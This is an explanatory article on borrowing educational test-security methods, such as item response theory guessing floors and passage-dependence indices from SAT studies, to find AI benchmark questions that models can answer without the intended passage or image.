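# Using Test-Security Methods to Find AI Benchmark Questions That Can Be Answered Without the Intended Evidence

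## What is the intended evidence, and how can a question be answered without it?

Test security is the part of educational testing that keeps exam questions confidential and finds scores that reflect something other than the skill being tested. Testing organisations have spent decades developing statistical methods for it. AI developers now face a version of the same problem with benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that they and outside researchers use to score AI models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that scores on safety benchmarks, which cover such things as refusing harmful requests and answering truthfully, already influence decisions about whether to release a model.

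An item is one question of a test or benchmark, together with its answer options and scoring key. Its author has some material or knowledge in mind that the test-taker should use to find the answer, and this is the intended evidence. For a question about a chart it is the chart, and for a reading question it is the passage. Take an invented reading item. The passage, some two hundred words long, describes farming in New England in 1816, and the question reads:

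> According to the passage, why did the harvest of 1816 fail in much of New England?
>
> A. Farmers planted too late.
>
> B. Haze from a distant volcanic eruption had dimmed the sunlight, and frosts struck during the summer months.
>
> C. Insects ate the seed.
>
> D. Nobody wanted to farm any more.

The key is B, and a test-taker who never sees the passage can reach it in at least three ways. The first is prior knowledge. Mount Tambora erupted in 1815, the following year became known as the year without a summer, and that story appears many times in the training data of a language model trained on much of the public web. The second is a leak. The model's training data may have contained the item or a near copy of it, which researchers call contamination, or the model may have web access and look the item up during the test. The third is the wording of the options. B is by far the longest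 and the only one that describes a mechanism, while D is silly, so someone who knows nothing about 1816 but has taken many multiple-choice tests would pick B. A regularity of this kind, left by the way people write or select items, is called an artifact. Any way to the right answer that bypasses the intended evidence is a shortcut.

This item is meant to measure reading comprehension. Psychologists call the ability or disposition that a test is meant to measure its construct, and they call a test valid for a purpose when its scores support the claims people make about that construct. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2026), a textbook, treats the construct as a hidden variable that causes the answers. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) describes exam development as eliminating other explanations for a result. If one student scores below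 another in science literacy, the developers have to show that the gap comes from science literacy and not from mathematical ability, general intelligence or chance. When a question has a shortcut, its developers have not eliminated one of the other explanations for a correct answer.

The harm done when a model answers without the intended evidence depends on how it does so. If it uses prior knowledge, the reading score partly measures what the model already knew. This may do little harm to a ranking, since models that know a lot often read well too, but it makes the score a poor guide to how the model will handle a document whose contents are new to it. A leak is worse, because a right answer then shows only that the model has seen this item and can't be used to predict how it will do on the next one. Skill at using artifacts does carry over to other items by the same writers or from the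 same production process, but not to real use, because people with questions about their own documents don't supply four answer options.

The routes also leave different traces, so no single method can identify them all. An artifact is in the item from the start, every test-taker can use it, and it still works when both the passage and the question are removed. Comparing this year's results with last year's will not expose it. A leak happens at a particular time and helps those who saw it, so the same comparison can expose it if some test-takers did not see the leaked item. Looking the item up online leaves no trace in the training data, and the tester can prevent it by turning off web access. Prior knowledge is not tied to a date in this way, but an author can defeat it by rewriting the passage so that the correct answer differs from the real-world one. Withholding the passage detects all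 of these routes but does not show which one was used.

### Ability, difficulty and the guessing floor

Most of the statistical methods start from a response matrix, a table of right and wrong answers with one row per test-taker (a person or a model) and one column per item. The average of a row is that test-taker's accuracy score. The average of a column is the share of test-takers who got that item right, which depends on their ability as well as the item's difficulty. An item that 80% of strong models solve may well be harder than one that 60% of weak models solve.

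Item response theory (IRT) separates the two. It assigns each test-taker an ability, written θ, and each item a few numbers of its own, and the analyst estimates all of them together by looking for values that make the observed rights and wrongs probable. In the two-parameter model, the probability P of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The item's difficulty, b, is on the same scale as ability. When θ equals b, the exponent is zero and P is one half. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply P rises as ability passes b. On an item with low discrimination, strong and weak test-takers do almost equally well, which often suggests a flaw in the item. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted this formula to the results of 102 language models and found that many of the low-discrimination items had a wrong answer key. The ability scale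 has no natural zero, so analysts usually set the average test-taker at 0 and the standard deviation at 1.

For a very weak test-taker the formula gives a probability close to zero. That cannot be right for a four-option item, where blind guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. The three-parameter model therefore adds a guessing floor, c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a simple interpretation of this expression. The test-taker knows the answer with probability F, given by the two-parameter formula, and otherwise guesses, with probability c of being right. The total probability of a correct answer is therefore F + (1 − F)c, which is the same expression rearranged.

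Suppose a weak model has θ = −1 and meets an item with a = 1.5 and b = 1. Then a(θ − b) = 1.5 × (−2) = −3. Since exp(3) is about 20.1, the two-parameter formula gives 1/21.1, or 0.047. With an ordinary floor of 0.25 the probability becomes 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.047, about 0.29. Now suppose that the options are as badly written as those in the New England item, and that test-takers with no idea of the answer still land on the key six times in ten. The probability is then 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.047, about 0.62. The same arithmetic at other abilities gives:

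| Ability θ | No floor | Floor c = 0.25 | Floor c = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| −1 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The sound item and the badly written one are 35 percentage points apart among the weakest test-takers, but only about two points apart among the strongest. A leaderboard that lists only strong models would therefore barely show the problem.

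### Why a high floor is a first hint

Cue answerability is how well a test-taker can answer an item from cues other than the intended evidence. A floor well above the chance rate suggests high cue answerability, because test-takers with hardly any of the ability are getting the item right and something else must be helping them. In human exams, the floor is often below the chance rate, according to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, and the usual explanation is that well-written wrong options attract people who half know the subject. A floor of 0.60 on a four-option item, where the chance rate is 0.25, should therefore stand out.

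*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for high floors in 11 benchmarks with 41,871 items, using a neural-network version of IRT with both floor and ceiling parameters. Average floors were highest on ARC-C, HellaSwag and MMLU, three multiple-choice benchmarks of science questions, everyday situations and academic knowledge. GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, is also multiple-choice but ranked in the middle, so format alone does not determine the floor. Zhou and colleagues attribute high floors to format cues and shortcuts, and they treat the extreme cases as possible contamination.

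The averages are believable, but the values for single items deserve much less trust because the analysis had only 12 test-takers, four of them weak models. If four models guess blindly on a four-option item, at least three of them will be right about 5% of the time. Across MMLU's 14,042 items, luck alone would make the weak models look suspiciously good on about 700. Zhou and colleagues checked stability by refitting on random subsets of the items, and the new floors correlated with the original ones at 0.83 or higher. But the same 12 models supplied the answers each time, so the check does not address the small number of models.

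Results from larger pools of models support the link with multiple choice. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted both formulas to about a hundred models and compared the half of the items that each formula ranked as most informative. On open-ended maths problems the two halves were nearly identical, with an overlap of 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, plausibly because models rarely guess the answer to such a problem. On multiple-choice knowledge questions the overlap was only 0.59. Floors also partly survived translation into other languages, as one would expect if the cues lie in the content of the options. This is weak evidence, though, because the maths problems showed the same stability without having any options.

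A high floor can also have nothing to do with the test-taker. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted IRT to eight safety benchmarks, adding a floor improved the fit on only HarmBench, by a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. HarmBench uses an AI judge to decide whether a model has refused a harmful request, and they suspect that the judge is lenient on some items. An analyst's choice of formula can also hide a high floor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) fixes the floor, c, at one divided by the number of options, which is a sensible way to correct for blind guessing. However, any success above that rate is then attributed to something else, usually to the item being easier or less discriminating. The two-parameter formula, which has no floor, has the same effect.

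### What the detectors look for

Both formulas assume that one ability dominates the answers and that, among test-takers of equal ability, answers to different items are independent. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) considers independence the more doubtful assumption for some AI benchmarks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of the textbook by Truong and Koyejo, illustrates how independence can fail with the example of several items that share one reading passage. Leaks also break independence, because a model trained on one item from a leaked file has probably been trained on the items near it. Models of similar overall ability also differ systematically in which items they do relatively well on, and *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) represents this pattern statistically by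 placing models and items on a common map.

These departures make it harder to rank models but can help identify shortcuts, although many have innocent causes, such as a model being good at mathematics and poor at law. Finding no departures is also weak evidence that a benchmark is free of shortcuts. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a benchmark of coding problems scraped from the web on which the answers fit a single scale that measures memorisation. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, the book's last chapter, holds that no purely statistical procedure can establish that a benchmark measures what its makers claim.

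Investigators therefore combine statistics with experiments, using three types of methods. They can run a partial-input test, which withholds the intended evidence to see whether test-takers still find the answer. They can compare groups of equal ability, or results from different dates, to find items that are unexpectedly easy for one group or have become easier over time. They can also check whether the pattern of right and wrong answers in a single test-taker's row of the matrix fits that test-taker's estimated ability.

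### How benchmarks differ from exams

Exam makers developed these methods with thousands of test-takers per exam, but benchmarks have far fewer models than questions. In the collection that Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data* describes, the response matrix for MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with ten options per question, has 48 rows for models and 12,257 columns for questions. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, has 19 rows and 1,792 columns, and CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, has 8 rows and 40 columns. With so few rows, the item estimates are unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had one of the larger pools, with 192 models, and split it in half. They picked the 25 items of the refusal benchmark AdvBench that discriminated best in one half and found that these items kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other half. Statistical priors that limit extreme values raised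 the figure to 68%.

Even these row counts overstate the number of independent test-takers, because many of the models are related. Of those 192 models, 36 came from Alibaba's Qwen family. Terminal-Bench, a test of computer administration, has 128 entries, but they are combinations of 42 models with 31 scaffolds, the software that lets a model act as an agent. This matters particularly for detecting leaks. A leak in a human exam usually reaches only some candidates, who can be compared with the rest. But if a base model has memorised an item, every model built on it may inherit the answer, and other developers' models may have memorised it too if they were trained on the same public web. The item then looks easy, and there is no unexposed group left for comparison.

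Benchmark questions are also usually less secret than exam questions. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) describes how exam developers often pilot their items to find the weak ones, and computerised exams can limit how often any one item appears. Benchmark makers usually publish everything so that others can reproduce the scores, and the items end up on the web, where developers collect training data. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency* warns that even items from a private pool can leak into later training data if too many of them are put to models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design* argues that developers also have good reason to optimise for a specific benchmark when their reputation, funding or regulatory standing depends on it. Adding more items does not solve these problems. Federiakin observes that thousands of items make the random error of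 a score very small, but that few benchmarks define their construct as clearly as exams do. A benchmark score can therefore be very precise without measuring what it was meant to measure.

AI models are much better subjects than people in one respect, because a researcher can give a model the same item hundreds of times, each time in a fresh session, and directly estimate how likely it is to give each answer. A person who sees an item twice remembers it, so an examiner gets one answer per person and has to infer that probability. The researcher can also show the same model the New England item with the passage, without it, and with only the four options, and no version will affect the answers to the others. An exam board would need a separate group of people for each version.

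## How did exam makers find questions that can be answered without the passage?

Education researchers gave one group of people a reading test in its normal form and a separate group the same questions and options without the passages. In *Passage Dependence of Multiple-Choice Items in Reading Comprehension Component*, Liang (2019) traces the first studies of this kind to the 1930s. Passage dependence is the degree to which an item needs its passage. If people need the passage to answer an item, those who don't see it should do no better than blind guessing.

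Test takers who answered the questions without the passages usually scored higher than random guessing would predict. In 1964 Preston gave 128 college freshmen 30 five-option items without the passages. They averaged 8.34 right answers, compared with the 6 expected from guessing. The largest study, by Tuinman in 1973–74, covered five major reading tests and 9,451 pupils in grades four to six. Their averages ranged from 32% to 50%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

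### The SAT without its passages

Interest faded in the 1980s and returned when psychologists turned to the SAT, the admissions exam that many US colleges use. *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT* (Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues, 1990) reports two experiments with 197 college students. In one, according to Liang, 61 undergraduates answered questions with the passages, without them, or without them after 15 minutes of coaching. All three groups scored well above chance. The coaching made no significant difference, and the researchers thought it had been too short.

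Katz and colleagues also found that students with higher verbal SAT scores did better without the passages, and that items that were hard in normal use tended to be hard without the passages too. They measured normal difficulty with equated delta, which reflects how ordinary test-takers did on an item, adjusted so that different editions of the exam are comparable. If understanding the passage were most of the task, removing it should have eliminated both correlations. It did not, so they concluded that scores depend substantially on factors unrelated to understanding the passage.

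Critics also tested the revised SAT that the College Board, which owns the exam, introduced in 1994. FairTest, a group that campaigns against the misuse of such exams, summarises a 1994 comparison by Katz and Lautenschlager in its *Selected Annotated Bibliography on The SAT* (2002). Without the passages, college students got 36% of the old SAT's reading items right and 43% of the new version's, when guessing would have got 20% right. For *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* (1999), Katz, Johnson and Pohl gave students two parallel forms of the revised test with and without passages. Scores without passages were again far above chance and correlated strongly with verbal SAT scores, and the researchers judged more than 60% of the items flawed.

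These studies are limited because they tested college students, who are older than the usual SAT taker and have mostly taken the test before. But high-school students can also beat chance without the passages. Powers and Wilson (1993) showed this in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, a report from Educational Testing Service (ETS), which developed the SAT for the College Board. They gave questions without passages to verbally able students in eight secondary schools. According to Viadero (1994), in *Testing Column*, these were 350 juniors. The students beat chance but did worse than 10,000 students who had taken the new test with its passages in a trial, by as much as 21 percentage points on some items. If the trial group was less able, that comparison understates how much the passages helped.

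Raw percentages from different tests are hard to compare because they include lucky guesses. We can remove the effect of guessing by rearranging the three-parameter model's guessing formula: F = (success rate − c) / (1 − c), where c is the chance rate and F is now the probability of finding the answer without using the passage. For the revised SAT, this gives (0.43 − 0.20) / 0.80, or about 0.29. The table applies the same correction to the older studies and to a 2012 study of the Nelson–Denny Reading Test, in which 115 undergraduates scored about twice the chance rate.

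| Items given without passages | Chance | Right answers | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preston's 30 items, 1964 | 20% | 28% | 0.10 |
| Tuinman's five school tests, 1973–74 | 25% | 32–50% | 0.09–0.33 |
| Old SAT | 20% | 36% | 0.20 |
| Revised SAT | 20% | 43% | 0.29 |
| Nelson–Denny, 2012 | about 20% | about 42% | about 0.28 |

The correction for guessing is crude, since someone who can rule out two of five options will guess right a third of the time. Still, it suggests that these test-takers could answer roughly a tenth to a third of the questions without the passage. That is a lot for a reading test, but they still needed the passage to answer most of the questions.

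### An index for single items

An average for the whole test does not tell its makers which items to rewrite. In 1972 Pyrczak proposed an index for single items, which Liang quotes as

I = Pe − Pm

Here Pe is the proportion of people expected to be right by chance, and Pm is the proportion who are actually right without the passage. An item that needs its passage scores about zero, and the index falls further below zero as the item becomes easier to answer without it. Tuinman objected that this ignores how people do when they have the passage. His own version, the Passage Dependence Index, is

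PDI = 1 − dpo / dpi

where dpo is the proportion right with the passage out and dpi the proportion right with the passage in. The higher the PDI, the more the item depends on its passage.

If 60% of students answer the New England item about the failed harvest correctly without the passage and 64% do with it, then I = 0.25 − 0.60 = −0.35, and PDI = 1 − 0.60/0.64 = 0.06. Suppose a second four-option item asks which crop survived the frosts. Again 60% answer correctly without the passage, perhaps because they know which crops are hardy, but 96% do with it. Pyrczak's index is still −0.35, while the PDI is 1 − 0.60/0.96 = 0.38. Reading the passage hardly helps with the first item but helps a great deal with the second, which is the difference Tuinman wanted to capture.

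A low PDI can also mean that an item is too hard. If 30% of pupils get an item right without the passage and 32% with it, its PDI is 0.06, the same as for the New England item, although hardly anyone can work out the answer with or without the passage. Scherich and Hanna seem to have met such items in 1977, when they computed the PDI for the Nelson Reading Skills Test with about 1,600 pupils. Many items came out as independent of the passage, but the researchers noted that the items seemed difficult and that having the passage did not help. The PDI also has no natural cut-off, because even a perfect item's value depends on the number of options. A four-option item that 25% get right without the passage and everyone gets right with it has a PDI of 0.75, while a perfect five-option item has 0.80. It is safer to look at both percentages than at the PDI alone.

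The choice of index may not matter much. Hastings (1983), in *The Relationship of Passage Independent and Passage Dependent Test Items*, ranked the 60 items of a school reading test by four indices, including Pyrczak's and Tuinman's, and the four rankings were very similar. The number of test-takers matters more. Hastings had 71 fifth-graders answer without the passages, and in a group that size the proportion who get an item right can easily be off by ten percentage points by chance.

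Exam makers never universally adopted these checks, according to the preprint *Increasing the Routine Feasibility of Passage Independence Checks for Multiple Choice Tests*. The best version of the check needs a large field test with two groups, one that gets the passages and one that doesn't. The preprint proposes using language models in place of the group without passages.

### Testwiseness and outside knowledge

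A low PDI does not show how people found the answer. One possible explanation is testwiseness, the skill of using cues in a test's format to find the right answer whatever the subject. A student who picks B on the New England item because of its length would try the same thing on a chemistry test. Other tricks are to cross out options containing "always" or "never", or to choose the option that fits the question grammatically. Test-preparation courses teach these tricks. FairTest lists a 1987 report on a computer-based course for low-income students, described in the report as teaching testwiseness. The students' SAT scores rose by an average of 91 points, 51 of them on the verbal section. Some of that gain may have come from practice or ordinary learning, so it is at best an upper limit on the effect of testwiseness.

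A choices-only test isolates such cues by removing the question as well as the passage. Sparfeldt and colleagues gave one to 764 fourth-graders in 2012, using items from PIRLS, an international reading assessment. The children never beat chance when they saw only the answer options. When they also saw the questions, they beat chance on items about an informational text but not on items about two stories, as Liang reports. Adults might have spotted cues in the options that the children missed, since nine- and ten-year-olds have had little time to become testwise.

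The difference between stories and informational texts suggests that prior knowledge matters. Many people already know something about volcanoes, but they can't know what happens in an invented story before reading it. *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items* (2024) found that the news-article items most human annotators could guess were guessable mainly because they asked about something widely known. Items were harder to guess when they asked what the text itself said about a topic, because several options could be plausible. On the Nelson–Denny test, students without passages did better on science questions than on the others, and one group of researchers suspected this was because the passages came from secondary-school textbooks.

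Katz, Johnson and Pohl also attributed success on the revised SAT to outside knowledge, based on a regression analysis. But they defined outside knowledge broadly, to include knowledge of the passage's subject, knowledge of the social and physical world, and skills specific to multiple-choice tests. Their definition therefore does not distinguish a student who knows about volcanoes from one who picks the longest option.

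### The case for the defence

Powers and Wilson had a different explanation. After answering without the passages, the students filled in a questionnaire about their strategies. The two they cited most often were choosing answers consistent with the other questions and reconstructing the passage's main theme from the whole set of questions and answers. Suppose the New England item came with another asking why the author mentions the eruption of 1815. A student who reads both can work out that the passage is about a volcanic winter, then look for options that fit. This takes careful reading and inference, even without the passage.

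These strategies were also more likely than the others to lead to right answers, which is better evidence than how often students used them. Powers and Leung (1995), in *Answering the New SAT Reading-Comprehension Questions Without the Passages*, published the same findings in a journal. A 2002 study of an English exam in China, with 205 university students and a revised version of the same checklist, also found that reasoning strategies were the most common. ETS even described the task as a test of reasoning in its own right in the title of Powers (1995), *Performance by Gender on an Unconventional Verbal Reasoning Task*. Students had to report on their own thinking afterwards, which weakens this evidence because people remember a deliberate strategy more easily than a vague sense that an option sounded familiar. A sample chosen for verbal ability may also reason more than most.

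Two studies looked more directly at clues from other questions. In 1991, Katz and colleagues shuffled the questions so that items about the same passage were out of order. According to FairTest's summary, students still beat chance and did not do significantly worse than those who got the questions in order. Clues from other questions could not be the whole explanation, and the researchers pointed instead to test-taking skills or to cultural knowledge that item writers share with students. Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, another ETS report, found that students guessed a higher percentage of items correctly without the passage when the set had more items. The two results are compatible if students use clues from other questions when they have them but can still beat chance without them.

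Freedle and Kostin took this to mean that removing the passages partly creates the problem it is supposed to measure. Students have less need to piece together the theme from the questions when they have the passage, so their scores without it are artificially high. Freedle and Kostin also found that the more items there were in a set, the more closely an item's score without the passage correlated with its score with the passage. They argued that people search for a coherent theme in both cases, and concluded that the SAT reading test is probably a valid measure of its construct. Katz and colleagues had used a similar correlation to argue the opposite. Such a correlation shows that the two conditions have something in common, but the two sides disagreed about what it was.

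Freedle and Kostin also used item difficulty to argue that students were using the passages. They reasoned that if students ignored the passages, features of the passages should not affect difficulty. *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?* (1994) used regression to predict the difficulty of reading items from 65 variables, 46 describing the passage and 19 the question. Passage variables accounted for a substantial share of the differences in difficulty, sometimes more than half, and question variables accounted for little. *Does the text matter in a multiple choice test of comprehension?* later reported a similar result for 337 listening items from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. Variables that mostly described the spoken text explained at least 33% of the variance in difficulty, and variables describing only the item explained very little.

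### The reply, and what the dispute settled

Katz and Lautenschlager (1995), in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, replied that the high correlation between performance with and without the passages was a more important finding than the high success rate without them. They also pointed out that the regression assumes that the 19 question variables measure whatever people use to answer without the passage.

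That assumption is doubtful. The length of an option or a negative in the question is a poor indicator of whether students already know the answer. Passage variables are also an imperfect measure of reading the passage, because a passage about an obscure branch of chemistry comes with questions on the same topic, which can make them harder even for people who never see the passage. The regression is good evidence against the extreme view that passages are irrelevant, but it cannot show how many questions people could have answered without them.

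The defence has better support from Hastings, who compared the items that depended most on their passages with those that depended least and found that scores on the two kinds were highly related. The kind of item may therefore matter little when a test ranks a large and varied group of pupils, but it matters more when the test has to identify poor readers. In a 2006 study of the Gray Oral Reading Test, Keenan and Betjemann found that undergraduates could answer 86% of the questions at above-chance rates without the passages. Children with a reading disability did as well as other children on the items that did not need the passage and worse on the items that did. A test made up mostly of items that do not need the passage could therefore fail to detect a reading disability.

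Neither side disputed that students could often answer questions without the passage, and ETS's own data confirmed it. Scoring above chance without the passage proves that it is not always needed, but not how students found the answers. They could have inferred them from other questions, known the subject, or used general test-taking skills (testwiseness). Researchers are now having the same argument about language models.

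## How much can AI models answer when the evidence is withheld?

An AI version of the exam makers' test appeared in 2018, for a task in which a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang et al., 2025) cites two papers from that year in which classifiers that saw only the hypothesis scored far higher than they would have by always giving the most common answer.

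For questions about documents, results now depend heavily on whether a model could already know what the documents contain. *CL-bench* (2026) had experts write contexts around new or very obscure knowledge, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of 1,000 tasks when the context was removed. *RECON* (2026), a test of reasoning over long case files, put all 1,604 of its questions to three models without the files and flagged 190 (11.8%) as answerable from prior knowledge. That count is probably low, because the prompt told the models to abstain unless they were confident, and *RECON* flagged a question only when more than one model asserted the right answer. Still, both figures are at or below the bottom of the range for students, who could answer roughly a tenth to a third of the questions on reading tests without the passages.

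### Questions about missing images

Without the evidence, models do much better on benchmarks that pair questions with images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models from late 2025 on six such benchmarks: three medical or biological, one of academic questions and two about videos. They ran each benchmark normally, then again with the same prompts but no images or video frames. The prompt for the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA, for example, still told the model to answer from the microscopy image and select exactly one option, without mentioning that the image was missing. The one OpenAI model ran at a lower reasoning setting without the images, but Asadi and colleagues found no significant difference between the two settings on the datasets where they compared them.

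Asadi and colleagues use the word mirage for an answer that describes an image the model never received, without any sign of doubt. They measure how much this matters for a benchmark with a ratio, the mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

On average, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy without the evidence. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the top.

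Newer models show a similar pattern on a benchmark whose makers tried to prevent it. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, wrote 1,116 questions about laboratory data such as spectra and gel images, then removed or revised those that could be answered from the text alone. They tested 28 models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with and without the images. Out of 31,248 answers in each condition, the models got 11,102 right with the images and 6,570 without them, or 59% as many. They pointed out that an image was missing in only 9.2% of the answers they gave without images.

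### Subtracting chance

The mirage score counts lucky guesses in both the numerator and the denominator, a flaw familiar from the older exam studies. If a model gets 80% of four-option items right with the images and 60% without them, its mirage score is 60/80 = 0.75. But blind guessing alone would get 25% right in either condition. Subtracting that from both gives (60 − 25) / (80 − 25) = 35/55, or about 0.64. The distortion is larger when questions have fewer options. A model that gets 75% of yes-or-no questions right with the images and guesses blindly without them has a mirage score of about 50/75 = 0.67, even though all its correct answers without the images are luck. One of the six benchmarks, the radiology set VQA-RAD, consisted of 430 yes-or-no questions, which may partly explain why the medical scores were so high.

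Asadi and colleagues report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three of the benchmarks, so we can make the correction for those results. MedXpertQA-MM contains medical exam questions with clinical images. MMMU-Pro contains college-level questions in 30 subjects. The version used here has four answer options per question, while the other two benchmarks have up to five.

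| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | After subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
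| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The corrected figures run from a quarter to nearly two thirds. These are still high for benchmarks of visual understanding, but they are a weaker result than the 70–80% average suggests. Asadi and colleagues also write that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the extra accuracy images added, which would put every mirage score above 0.5. But by their own counts, Gemini 3 Pro's mirage score is slightly below 0.5 on two benchmarks.

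Models also differ in how much the images help them. On MicroVQA, images add 37 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score and 18 to GPT-5.1's, though Gemini 3 Pro leads by only seven points when both have them. Gemini 3 Pro may rely more on the images. It may also have declined to answer more often when the image was missing, in which case its score without images understates how well it could have guessed.

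When questions have only two options, guessing can account for nearly all of a model's apparent ability to answer without the evidence. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took 960 items from ten visual benchmarks and reduced each to the right answer and one wrong one. GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, scored 88.4% with the images and 54.3% without. The ratio of the score without images to the score with them is 0.61, but after subtracting the 50% expected by chance from both scores, it is 4.3/38.4, or 0.11. None of the 20 models tested reached 60% without the images.

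When one answer is correct more often than the others, the chance baseline to subtract from a model's score is the score it would get by always giving that answer, not one divided by the number of options. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, giving two of the systems only the text. One of these, a medical language model, scored 55.3% overall, higher than two systems that received the X-rays. It scored 91.8% on a subset of questions about findings such as pneumonia, but every finding in that subset was present, so always answering yes would have scored 100%. On another subset, where yes and no were nearly balanced, it scored 46.4%, worse than always answering no.

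Luck also inflates any count of questions that at least one model can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues' data show that at least one of three models was right without the image on about three quarters of the questions in each benchmark. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions, and with four options on 58%. The models clearly beat guessing, but much of the three quarters is luck. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least one of five models was right without the image on 46% of questions across ten domains, from chest X-rays to scanned documents. It also reports a more useful figure, the accuracy that the image added in each domain, which ranged from 1 to 77 percentage points. An average over many domains can therefore hide how much the need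 for the image varies between them.

The easiest way to guard against lucky guesses is to ask each question more than once. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, tested a model three times on each of its 522 tasks without the image. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 on all three attempts. Many of the 67 had two possible answers, such as whether a rower passed in front of or behind another boat. Random guessing has a 7 in 8 chance of getting such a question right at least once in three attempts, but only a 1 in 8 chance of getting it right all three times.

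### How the prompt changes the result

To find questions that models can answer without the image, benchmark makers often tell a model that the image is gone and ask it to guess. When Asadi and colleagues added a sentence telling GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asking it to "take your best guess based on your knowledge", its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, the model did better without the added sentence in 23 of the 30 subjects and worse in 5. A benchmark maker who used this prompt would therefore have missed some of the questions that GPT-5.1 could answer without the image.

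Asadi and colleagues think that a model told to guess relies cautiously on obvious clues, while a model that behaves as if it had an image also draws on subtler patterns. This is plausible, but they tested only one model this way. The added instruction also asked the model to write down its reasons, so the two conditions differed in more than whether the model knew the image was missing. Most of their ordinary prompts named the benchmark, and doing so raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on both benchmarks they checked. They suspect that the model had learned the benchmark's patterns from its public training questions or had seen some of the test questions.

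*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related explanation, that mirages come in two kinds. Sometimes the model answers from the text alone, and sometimes it forms something like an internal picture and answers from that. Telling a model that there is no image might then suppress only the second kind, which would fit the drop under the guessing prompt. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of two open models to distinguish between answers that stayed nearly the same without the image and answers to questions where the model had detected that the image was missing. The classifiers worked best on VQA-RAD, where the questions contain few clues and most need a particular image, and less well on benchmarks whose questions contain more clues. The researchers call their explanation a hypothesis and have not yet tested it by intervening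 on the activations.

A model's response to a missing image can also be a poor guide to how it uses an image it is given. When Lotfinia and colleagues removed the X-ray, Google's Gemma 4 (26B) declined to answer every question about whether a finding was present, while Alibaba's Qwen3-VL (32B) still answered and kept 64% of its correct answers. The mirage score would therefore make Gemma look entirely dependent on the image and Qwen mostly independent of it. But when they kept the question and substituted an X-ray from another patient for whom the opposite answer was correct, Gemma changed 54% of its correct answers and Qwen 48%, so the two models used the images to a similar degree.

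Swapping in a different X-ray avoids this problem because the model still receives an ordinary image, so there is no missing evidence to trigger a refusal. But the tester needs a second image with a known answer, which is easy to find for a yes-or-no question about pneumonia and hard to find for a question about one particular diagram. Most testers will have to keep removing the evidence. Their results are easier to interpret if they report the prompt, the number of refusals and whether they counted refusals as wrong answers.

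### Training a model on the options alone

A prompted test shows how a model performs without the evidence, but not how much the remaining text reveals about the answer, because the wording may contain patterns the model hasn't learned. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) treats its prompted choices-only accuracies as a lower bound because better prompts might raise them. Training a model to find these patterns is a more demanding test.

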